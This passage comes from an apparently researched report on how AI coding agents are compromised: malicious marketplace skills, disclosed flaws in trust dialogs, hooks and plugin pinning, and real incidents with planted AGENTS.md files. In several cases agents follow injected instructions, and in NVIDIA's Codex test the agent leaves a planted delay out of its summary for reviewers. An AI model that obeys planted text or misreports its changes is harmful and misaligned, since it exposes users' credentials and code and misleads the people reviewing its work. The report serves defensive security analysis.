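- A suspicious instruction is text or code that resembles an attack, such as a hidden command to ignore the user.
- A confirmed malicious package is one that a person has reviewed, or a test has run, and found to be deliberately harmful.

### ToxicSkills

The security company Snyk (2026) published the best-known survey, ToxicSkills, and Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) give the details in a separate paper, *Technical Report*. The researchers scanned 3,984 skills, covering everything hosted on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, up to 3 February 2026. For comparison, they scanned the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Their scanner combines fixed rules with language models that judge each skill.

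The scanner raised at least one alert for 1,467 skills (36.8%). For 534 (13.4%), at least one alert was critical, meaning that the scanner detected prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. The researchers reviewed some of the flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. This is a minimum, because they didn't have time to review every alert. However, they counted copies published under different names separately, and one account had uploaded more than 40 similar skills.

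Both figures in the headline of Snyk's public summary, "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", are wrong. According to the technical report, the prompt injection check flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills, and the 1,467 include skills that only read web pages or handle payments. The summary also gives 10.9% as the share of skills that contain passwords or other secrets, but the technical report gives 0.7%.

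The summary offers two results as evidence that its numbers are "real risk, not scanner noise", but neither is strong. The critical checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but the researchers had found those skills by reviewing the scanner's own alerts, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. The checks also flagged none of the 100 popular skills, but a scanner that wrongly flags 3% of harmless skills would still flag none out of 100 about 5% of the time. Snyk sells security products and promotes several of them in the summary.

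### What a 3% error rate does

When malicious packages are rare, a scanner that wrongly flags only 3% of harmless packages can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 packages in a marketplace are malicious. The scanner wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless packages. Even if it also finds all 100 malicious ones, only 100 of its 397 alerts (25%) are correct. Counting every alert as malware would overstate the number of malicious packages about fourfold.

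If only 16 of the 10,000 packages were malicious, the scanner would raise about 300 false alarms and at most 16 correct ones. It would still be useful for choosing which packages to review, since a flagged package is much more likely to be malicious than an unflagged one. But the number of alerts would greatly overstate the number of malicious packages.

### The survey of 42,447 skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their main result is that 26.1% of these remaining skills had a vulnerability, although Li, Wu and colleagues and others cite this rate for all 42,447. The true rate may have been higher if malicious skills were more likely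 to have been deleted.

The researchers searched for suspicious patterns with fixed rules and ready-made classifiers, then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assess each candidate. Their broad definition of "vulnerability" covers deliberate malice, careless programming and anything that could enable harm. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only minor problems, such as not specifying an exact version of a software package they depend on.

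Another 5.2% had patterns that Liu, Wang and colleagues describe as probably malicious. Their manual review suggests that this description is too strong, since only 23 of the 87 skills with the highest risk showed clear signs of malicious intent.

Two researchers also labelled 200 skills by hand to test the system. It found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 others, a false positive rate of 5.8%. 87% of its alerts were correct, because vulnerabilities in this broad sense are common. With the same false positive rate, most alerts would be false in a search for something as rare as malware.

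### Confirmed malicious skills

Several of the same researchers then looked for malicious skills specifically. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. An automated search flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two people reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of the flagged skills and 0.16% of the total. The marketplaces removed all 157.

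This is also a minimum, particularly for persistent attacks. The researchers reviewed 413 of the flagged skills that the test did not confirm and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. At that rate, the test would have missed about 80 such attacks among all the unconfirmed skills. Most of the others in the sample had triggers that did not activate within the 60-second limit.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate from about 150,000 skills in seven marketplaces. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them, about 0.27% of all the skills, were malicious. Every marketplace had some malicious skills, including those that already scanned for them.

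A few attackers can account for most of the malicious skills that a survey finds. In the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% of them to two accounts. One automated campaign can therefore change the proportion of malicious skills in a marketplace within days.

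It can also distort tests of scanners. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, ranked near the top when Guo and colleagues tested scanners only on these real samples, but near the bottom on their full benchmark, which includes many more kinds of attack.

### Scanners that disagree

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' scanners each flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

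The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and compared each skill with the project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A skill that reads cloud passwords, for example, may be normal in a project that manages cloud servers.

This supports the view that most alerts are false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many flagged skills are malicious. A language model made the comparison from short extracts, and an attacker could write a project to match a malicious skill. The manual check covered only 18 repositories. The comparison also left out ClawHub, where the best-known campaigns took place.

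Holzbauer and colleagues found another risk that scanning a skill's contents would miss. Some marketplaces link to a skill's GitHub repository instead of keeping their own copy. In 121 cases, the link led to one of seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have registered. The attacker could then have replaced a harmless skill with a malicious one under the same marketplace listing. One of the affected skills had 2,032 downloads.

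The most recent full count of ClawHub is from 31 May 2026. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that the marketplace's review system rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) as malicious. A "suspicious" rating means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. The ratings come almost entirely from a language model, GPT-5.5, and the researchers warn against treating them as established fact. A skill can be rated malicious for breaking the marketplace's rules, for example by helping users get past websites' bot checks, even if it doesn't attack the person who installs it.

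The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose marketplace they studied, and NVIDIA, which makes one of the marketplace's scanners. Their results reflect poorly on both. NVIDIA's scanner flagged 48.7% of all skills but only 14 of the 206 rated malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of them. NVIDIA's scanner mostly assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests, whereas VirusTotal looks for known malware in the skill's files.

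| Survey | Skills analysed | Flagged | Judged malicious | Basis of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 36.8% | 1.9% | Manual review of some alerts |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | No overall rate | Manual review of the 87 riskiest skills |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% | Test runs, then manual review |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 0.4% | 0.27% | Manual review |
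| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 38.1% | 0.3% | Automated rating |

The share of skills flagged varies almost a hundredfold across the surveys, but four of them put the malicious share between 0.16% and 1.9%. The highest figure comes from a survey of ClawHub during a wave of malicious uploads.

### The campaigns on ClawHub

According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the security company Antiy, Koi Security discovered a coordinated campaign on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and named it ClawHavoc. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Antiy counted 1,184. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds. The counts were taken at different times and may treat copies differently, so they shouldn't be added together.

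Most of these skills delivered ordinary malware. They typically told the agent or the user to install a supposedly necessary program, which then stole passwords or cryptocurrency. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, some skills also set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill.

There is less evidence on changes to agents' persona and memory files. Snyk warns that malicious skills can alter an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files so that their influence lasts, and advises users to check both, but none of the checks in its survey counted such changes. Guo and colleagues found that a small group of their 703 skills targeted the agent's identity, its sessions or the priority of its instructions, rather than the computer. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026)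 describes skills that plant further hidden skills. Attackers have tried to change how agents behave in later sessions, but the surveys don't establish how often they succeeded.

A skill can also have a lasting influence without being malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one from Moltbook, a social network for agents, that regularly checked for updates and replaced its own instructions with whatever the website supplied. Whoever controlled the website could have changed the behaviour of every agent that used the skill. The researchers do not allege that Moltbook abused this feature.

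When the campaigns began, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub without a security review. ClawHub responded by removing or labelling the reported skills. It also began checking new skills with VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those it judged malicious.

Unit 42 then examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two stole data from Mac computers, and a third delivered similar malware in a form designed to evade scanners. The fourth put the publisher's affiliate links into financial advice. It fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change them without updating the skill. The fifth pooled users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to manipulate a token's price.

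Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how it chose them, so the five cases show that screening can fail but not how often. Unit 42 also advertises Palo Alto Networks' products in the article. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Koc and colleagues describe digital signatures for skills as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented.

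The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of victims. Li, Wu and colleagues mention a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations, though attackers can inflate such figures. Even a genuine installation doesn't mean the attack worked, since success rates in laboratory tests varied widely between agents.

### Settings and tool servers

Far fewer surveys cover the settings in ordinary projects. The most detailed is *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from the software company Red Hat. The team found 9,295 candidate repositories through GitHub topics, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. Removing duplicates and repositories with too little agent configuration left 3,171, of which 2,660 were complete agent setups and 511 were collections of skills.

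Their scanner applies fixed rules to the files. A second program checked its findings, a language model assessed the disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. The scan, dated 6 September 2026, found at least one of two kinds of security exposure in 409 setups (15.4%):

- In 260 setups (9.8%), the settings named an MCP server package without fixing its version. Among the 1,063 setups with any MCP settings, the rate was 24.5%.
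- In 165 setups (6.2%), the settings or a skill gave the agent broad permission in advance to run commands.

These are risky features. If a setup doesn't pin a server to one version, the harness may later run a different version without any change to the project. An attacker who took over the package could then reach future sessions, but an unpinned version doesn't show that anyone has done this. Kapner and colleagues didn't run any of the setups, so they don't know which settings took effect.

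The researchers also found that their scanner and the program checking it had made the same mistake. Both treated permission to use a file-search command as permission to run any program, because the command can start other programs. Claude Code still asks for approval when the command does this, so they removed 62 findings. Agreement between two scanners is therefore weak evidence when both rely on the same assumption.

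The survey excluded 1,633 repositories that had only instruction files, and its rules did not cover hostile text in such files. It therefore can't show how many public AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files are malicious, although *Bad Memory* and similar experiments test these files.

There is even less evidence on tool servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. None of these surveys gives a rate for confirmed malicious servers.

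## Security flaws disclosed in shipped products

The harm a suspicious file can do depends partly on the product that loads it. Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated several ways to compromise real coding agents so that the effect lasts beyond the session.

A disclosure shows that an attack was possible in one version of a product under conditions the researchers chose, but not how many users meet those conditions or whether attackers use the method. A single working demonstration is strong evidence when the attack uses a hook or start-up command, which should run for anyone with the same version and settings. But one demonstration doesn't establish the success rate when the attack depends on the model following text.

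The number of disclosures is also a poor way to compare vendors. Claude Code appears in most of the cases below, but this may only be because researchers study it more.

### Settings that arrive with a repository

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they found in Claude Code while working for the security company Check Point. All three involved settings files stored in a repository. To exploit them, an attacker had to get a change into a project or publish their own, then wait for a developer to open it with Claude Code.

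In the first flaw, Claude Code ran a project's start-up hooks as soon as the user accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the folder. The dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt before any command ran, but none appeared. Anthropic's fix, five weeks after the report, was a clearer warning. Datadog later confirmed in tests on trusted repositories that hooks still ran once the user agreed.

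The second flaw, listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, was more serious because it didn't depend on the user's answer. A repository's settings could approve the repository's own MCP servers, and the harness then started them before the user had time to read the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in 19 days. The harness now starts servers only after the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings.

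The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a repository redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. This exposed the user's API key, which gives access to a paid Anthropic account, and again it happened before the user had answered the dialog. Since 28 December 2025, two months after the report, Claude Code has sent no requests until the user accepts.

In the first two cases, the malicious setting stays in the repository, reaches everyone who clones it and takes effect each time the agent starts. In the third, the stolen key can outlast the setting. Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key in their own test workspace to get around a limit on downloading files. They conclude that a thief could read, add or delete files in a workspace shared by several developers. Updating Claude Code prevents new thefts, but a key already stolen keeps working until its owner cancels it.

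The fix for the hooks flaw is also less durable than the other two, because it relies on a warning that a later redesign can remove. According to Adversa AI's May 2026 report *TrustFall*, version 2.1 later removed a similar warning from the trust dialog. Earlier versions told users when a project came with its own MCP servers and let them decline those servers. In version 2.1.129, a malicious project could approve and start its own server as soon as the user trusted the folder.

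Adversa AI told SecurityWeek that Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and Copilot behaved the same way, and that "yes" was the default answer in all four. These results are consistent with Anthropic's fix for CVE-2025-59536, because the server still starts only after the user has answered, although the user has less information when answering.

### Approvals that outlasted what they covered

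Cursor, an AI code editor, asked users only once to approve each MCP server in a project's settings. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), also from Check Point, reports that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name. If someone later changed the command behind that name, Cursor ran the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking again. The attacker needed write access to a shared repository or to the settings file on the victim's computer, and the victim had to have already approved the harmless version of the command.

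Cursor released a fix in version 1.3, 13 days after the report. Any change to the settings, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the fix themselves. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes a separate advisory in which Cursor acknowledged that the flaw allowed "remote and persistent code execution". The flaw's severity score is 7.2 out of 10.

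Marketplaces often protect against later changes by pinning a plugin to one exact, reviewed version of its code. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. The replacement plugin would run with the user's permissions and remain installed.

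Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that the attacker could be the plugin's own author, someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, or a new owner of the repository. AIR reports that such takeovers had already affected 925 skills in use. It calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim, who must already have the plugin, doesn't have to do anything when the malicious version arrives.

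A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent fetches the pinned version on the user's machine. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), fixing the agent takes only one extra check, which compares the code received with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR told all four vendors in June 2026, and their responses differed:

- Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June.
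- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August.
- Digital Matters found no sign of a fix for Copilot when it checked on 27 September, although GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to such changes.
- Google confirmed in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring for most users.

The new check appears in the Codex changelog but not in Claude Code's release notes. Digital Matters also found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four vendors. An organisation that relies on release notes or vulnerability databases to decide which updates are urgent could easily have missed this one.

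AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected. The "millions of agents affected" in its headline refers to how widely people use the four products, not to how many had a plugin whose owner turned hostile. AIR reports no such attack. The evidence for the flaw is strong, since OpenAI's own changelog describes the missing check.

A pin also can't protect content outside the package. On 22 June 2026, AIR reported an experiment with a skill for designing web pages. The skill contained no malicious instructions, but it referred agents to a documentation page that AIR controlled. The page was harmless when the maintainers of a popular marketplace accepted the skill. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page, so agents received new instructions even though nobody had edited the skill. The new instructions only made agents send the user's email address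 to AIR.

The attacker needed a published skill, control of the linked page and a way to attract users, but no access to any victim's computer or project. AIR attracted users with an Instagram advertisement. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill because the scanners examined only the submitted files. AIR's claim to have reached about 26,000 agents is less certain, because nobody else has confirmed it and AIR was launching its own marketplace at the time.

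This case has no patch because no single product had a bug. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky, since the pages can change after someone has checked the skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found the skill file still public on 23 September, three months after AIR's report.

Linked content can also change without the skill's author planning it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 349 skills citing example web addresses that had begun redirecting to scams.

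### Flaws that begin with malicious code

In the remaining two cases, the attacker's code was already running before it touched the agent's files.

Cisco tested what such code could do to Claude Code's memory. The user had to ask the agent to set up an untrusted repository, accept the trust dialog and approve installing the project's packages. One of the packages then changed the notes that Claude Code keeps for every project, the hooks that apply to all the user's sessions, and a command-line setting that kept the memory feature on. The changes therefore affected unrelated projects and survived a reboot. In one example, the agent recommended storing an API key in a source file that the developer would share with colleagues, and gave no security warning.

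Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing the user's memories from the high-priority system prompt, which Cisco believes significantly reduces the problem. The change gives the notes less authority but doesn't restrict who can write them, so a malicious package could still alter the files. Cisco doesn't report any change to hooks, whose output also enters the context. The version is therefore better described as a partial mitigation. Cisco gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much less often the model follows a planted note after the change.

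NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a similar test on Codex. The researchers added a malicious library to a very small program and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library ran in Codex's environment, it wrote an instruction file. Codex followed the instructions in the file, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary for reviewers.

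It is less clear what persisted here than in Cisco's case. Each Codex task ran in a new, isolated environment, and the instruction file was not in the project's version history, so the file would probably have disappeared after the task. But as long as the project depended on the library, the library could write the file again in every later task. The delay would also stay in the program if a reviewer accepted the change.

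NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what it added to the usual risk of a compromised dependency, and how visible the change would be to a reviewer. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", though it sees the attack as a new dimension of an existing danger.

### The dispute over responsibility

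The table compares the cases, including the report that Anthropic declined.

| Case | What the attacker needed | What lasted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, project hooks | A change to the repository; the user trusts the folder | The hook, in every clone | Clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A change to the repository; the user starts the agent there | The server setting, in every clone | Fixed, September 2025 |
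| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | A change to the repository; the user starts the agent there | The setting and the stolen key | Fixed, December 2025 |
| Claude Code, *TrustFall* | A malicious repository; the user trusts the folder | The server setting, in every clone | Anthropic declined the report |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Write access to the settings; an earlier approval | The changed command | Fixed in version 1.3 |
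| Four agents, Plugin4Shell | Control of an installed plugin's repository | The replacement plugin | Fixed in Claude Code and Codex; no Copilot fix found by 27 September 2026; no fix planned for Gemini CLI |
| Skill with a changed page | A published skill; control of the linked page | The installed skill and its link | No patch; the risk was already in Anthropic's documentation |
| Claude Code, memory | A malicious package that the user installs | Notes, hooks and a command-line setting | Partial mitigation in version 2.1.50 |
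| Codex, instruction file | A malicious dependency | The dependency and any code a reviewer accepts | OpenAI planned no changes |

Vendors mostly fixed flaws in which the product did something the user hadn't agreed to, such as starting a server before the user answered the prompt or running a command other than the approved one. They were more reluctant to fix flaws in which the attacker relied on permission the user had given. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much that permission covers.

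Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any scripts that run as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the dependencies they install. This position is strongest when malicious code is already running on the developer's computer. Such code can read the user's passwords, change the user's files and install ordinary malware. A coding agent runs with the same permissions, so it can't reliably protect its own files. In Cisco's test, the package also changed the user's command-line settings, and an attacker who couldn't alter the agent's memory would have had many other ways to stay on the machine.

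Anthropic applies similar reasoning to repositories. It declined the *TrustFall* report because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder has agreed to the project's whole configuration. There are good reasons for this too. Shared settings are meant to give everyone on a team the same tools automatically, and developers already accept that building an unfamiliar project runs its code. If the harness asked about every hook and server separately, many users would probably approve them without reading.

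Phoenix Security reported that a helper for supplying login details to Claude Code could run arbitrary commands. Anthropic replied that this was by design, as with the equivalent helper in the version control system Git. Phoenix Security disputes the comparison.

Researchers reply that the agent extends an attacker's access in time and reach. Ordinary malware can also survive the removal of the package that installed it, but the agent keeps working on the attacker's behalf. It can apply a planted note to projects the attacker has never seen, and the resulting code reaches colleagues who never installed the package. A developer who cleans the computer may also overlook the note, because it is ordinary text stored where the agent normally keeps text.

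NVIDIA's test shows how an attack through a coding agent can reach beyond an isolated environment. The malicious library ran in such an environment, with the agent's internet access turned off. Ordinary malware there would have had little to steal and no easy way to send it out. But the agent's proposed change was meant to leave the environment, so it could bring the attacker's changes into the project under a misleading summary.

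OpenAI's response is reasonable too. The library would also run wherever developers or customers ran the finished program, and it could probably have changed the source code directly. A reviewer who read the code would see the delay. The agent mainly made a malicious change look like routine work. How much that matters depends on how carefully people review agents' code, and NVIDIA doubts that human review can keep up with the growing amount of it.

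The researchers' argument about consent is harder to answer. A person who clones a project and asks an agent to explain it may not intend to run it. If trusting the folder starts a program, the agent has treated their decision to read the project as permission to run it. Adversa AI stresses that Claude Code's dialog no longer mentions the servers it is about to start, so even a careful user may not realise that answering "yes" starts them.

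A user who approves a plugin once may also receive later changes to it that they never approved. Red Hat's (2026) guidance on Claude Code plugins notes that every plugin component inherits all the user's permissions and that, unless the plugin is pinned, reinstalling it fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment.

In automated pipelines, nobody is there to answer the dialog. Adversa AI's version of the attack for these systems needed no keypress, but it worked only if the pipeline ran the agent on untrusted code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust in non-interactive use after a flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

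The vendors have the better argument about malicious code that already runs freely on a developer's computer, and the researchers have the better one about repositories that a user has only opened. Even in the first case, Anthropic's change to memory shows that vendors can reduce the damage without accepting responsibility for the attack. In the second, a harness could meet much of the researchers' objection by listing the commands it is about to run and asking the user again when they change. Cursor's fix already asks again when an MCP server's commands change, and it doesn't require the editor to defend itself against other software on the machine.

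## Attacks observed in real use

Researchers who found flaws in shipped products chose their own targets and conditions, but during 2026 security companies also found files that attackers had planted for coding agents to load. In the best-known case, as with most of the malicious skills on ClawHub, attackers used the agent mainly to start ordinary malware.

### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, a kind of malware that spreads by itself. It steals credentials from developers' computers and uses them to reach more projects. Its early waves spread through poisoned software packages, which run malicious code when someone installs them.

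Later attacks changed source repositories directly instead of going through packages. HaystackID's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* describes an analysis of five such repositories by the security company SafeDep, including the open-source project mantine-datatable. A malicious commit added a program to the repository and set it to start from Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, the code editor VS Code or the project's own test command.

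On 5 June 2026, the Miasma worm reached the source code of durabletask, a Microsoft project. CyberSensus' *A Worm That Keeps Coming Back* reports that a group known as TeamPCP had infected the project's package in May. The June commit added settings files that ran code when a developer opened the repository. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that, in Claude Code, the attackers used a hook that runs at the start of a session. A few hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep that took 105 seconds.

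GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, but an automated sweep may have included clean ones as a precaution. Many headlines treat all 73 as infected, including The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*.

Microsoft and GitHub confirmed much less. Microsoft said, as quoted by PureSource News, "We have temporarily removed some repositories as we investigate potential malicious content." GitHub's notice on the disabled pages cited only a violation of its terms of service. Neither statement says how many repositories were infected or confirms that the malware stole anyone's credentials. 404 Media, which also obtained a statement from Microsoft, reports in *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* that the exact details of the breach are unclear.

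The takedown itself caused some of the disruption. One of the disabled repositories contained a tool that other projects use to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, so their automated deployments broke. GitHub later restored access to the repository, according to VPNCentral's *73 Microsoft GitHub repositories disabled after Miasma malware campaign* (2026).

### What Miasma needed an agent for

Miasma worked without a model following any instructions, because the harness runs start-up hooks itself. At least two of the five triggers don't need an agent, since a developer can set them off by opening a folder in VS Code or running the project's tests by hand. Once the program started, it behaved like other credential-stealing malware, searching for keys to cloud services, the contents of password managers and the settings of more than 90 developer tools.

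Agents probably gave the attackers more opportunities, since starting a session in a project can be enough to run its code. Agents also routinely run a project's tests, which was the riskiest task in the CIPR experiments.

SafeDep says the attack begins when a developer clones an affected repository and opens it in a coding agent, but Claude Code runs a project's hooks only after the user has trusted the folder. This requirement may not have stopped many people, since a Microsoft repository looks trustworthy. A developer who had trusted the folder before the malicious commit would probably not have been asked again.

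In this attack, only the planted settings count as persistent environment poisoning. Disabling a repository prevents new downloads, but every existing copy keeps the malicious settings until someone updates or deletes it.

The Microsoft and mantine-datatable cases may also differ in important ways. SafeDep describes a 4.3 MB program in the mantine-datatable case, while PureSource News gives 28 KB for the Microsoft case. If SafeDep's description holds for the whole campaign, Miasma would be among the first publicly documented worms to use coding agents' settings as a trigger.

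### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 did depend on a model following text. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October, reports that the company's monitoring software stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package on a customer's computer before any code ran. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering notes. The company could not find out how the file had got there.

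This is direct evidence that a planted instruction file led a working agent to attempt something harmful, but it is less clear how much harm would have followed. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the installation step used a macOS feature, but the campaign behind the package delivered malware to Windows computers. The package might therefore have done little on a Mac, although Forever Security advises treating any computer that has it as compromised.

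Forever Security suspects that a web page saved the file, and built a page that can do this without a click. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page in several browsers. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. The method therefore works, but nobody has shown that the attacker used it.

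The user also has to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run agents there, but its executive summary says that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants at all. If both claims were correct, nearly every company that used the assistants would also have run one in Downloads, so one claim is probably a loose version of the other. If "customer" means a whole company, a single session by one employee could be enough for the company to count. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many developers are exposed.

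### What Forever Security reproduced in tests

The company then tested the attack on Codex and Claude Code. The two tests differed in more than the agent.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction file | The attacker's file from the customer's computer | A new file that Forever Security wrote |
| Setting the agent changed | A new tool server, for every Codex session on the computer | The address that receives the agent's requests, for one project |
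| Main result | The program ran in over 90% of attempts | The agent changed the setting in about half of attempts |
| Effect on later sessions | Codex starts the attacker's server again | Claude Code sends its requests to the attacker's server |

Most of the Codex attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The rate of over 90% therefore measures how often Codex followed the file, and gives little information about what the malware would have done.

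Accounts of the Claude Code test disagree about what happened in half of the attempts. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the agent ran the attacker's commands. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, reports that the agent changed the setting in half of the attempts, and that code ran within the same session in only about a fifth. David's account fits Cornelißen's, because the changed setting is what exposed the user's login token. Forever Security used a captured token on Anthropic's real service and got responses as that user.

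The results can't show that Codex is less safe than Claude Code, because the two files contained instructions to do different things. Changing the setting in Claude Code also normally requires approval, and the model often refused. Cornelißen and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads* both give the results as percentages without the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty.

Both tests show how an attack can move to a more dangerous surface. The model may reject an instruction file each time it reads it. But if Codex follows the file once and adds the tool server, the harness will start that server in later sessions, in any folder, with no decision by the model. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not remove the server. The change in Claude Code affects only one project, but it lets the attacker's server send responses in place of the model's, including commands for the agent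 to run.

Anthropic had already fixed a flaw that let a repository redirect Claude Code's traffic before the user trusted the folder. The fix would not prevent Forever Security's version of the attack, in which the agent changes the setting during a session in a folder the user has already trusted.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not publicly responded to the research by 2 November. Both companies already advised users to start agents in a project's own folder. The widely repeated statement that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" is Forever Security's opinion. Reading an instruction file is normal behaviour for an agent, but a vendor could still decide never to treat a Downloads folder as a trusted project.

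### Files uploaded to VirusTotal

Google owns VirusTotal and can search the files that people upload to it. In May 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra described several of these files that targeted developers who use coding agents. The strength of the evidence varied widely from file to file.

The strongest case is a settings file in a folder presented as a coding challenge. The file was stored where Cursor keeps its project settings, and opening the folder made the developer's computer download and run code, without requiring a model to do anything. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it already tracked. The technique resembles campaigns that use fake technical tests to attack IT workers, which researchers often attribute to North Korea.

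One skill file contained instructions for the agent to send the user's credentials to an outside server and hide this from the user. After almost two months, no antivirus program had flagged the file. Google had little direct information about it, so it is unclear who wrote it or whether any agent ever loaded it.

Two more files redirected Claude Code to servers run by other companies, much as Forever Security's test did five months later. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra call the files suspicious and point out that one of the services had no verifiable company behind it and accepted only cryptocurrency. But both files included a key for the new service, and such services may just resell access to Claude, so some users may have installed the settings deliberately. Even then, they would be letting an unknown company read their prompts and source code.

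### Later incidents, October to December 2026

At the end of October, the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories with malicious instructions in AGENTS.md files, according to *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Alfred and Bob, 2026). If the count is right, attackers were planting instruction files on a larger scale than the Downloads case suggests. But the account is second-hand, and one of its two named authors is an AI agent, so the figure needs support from JFrog's own data. The count also doesn't show how many people cloned the repositories or how many agents followed the instructions.

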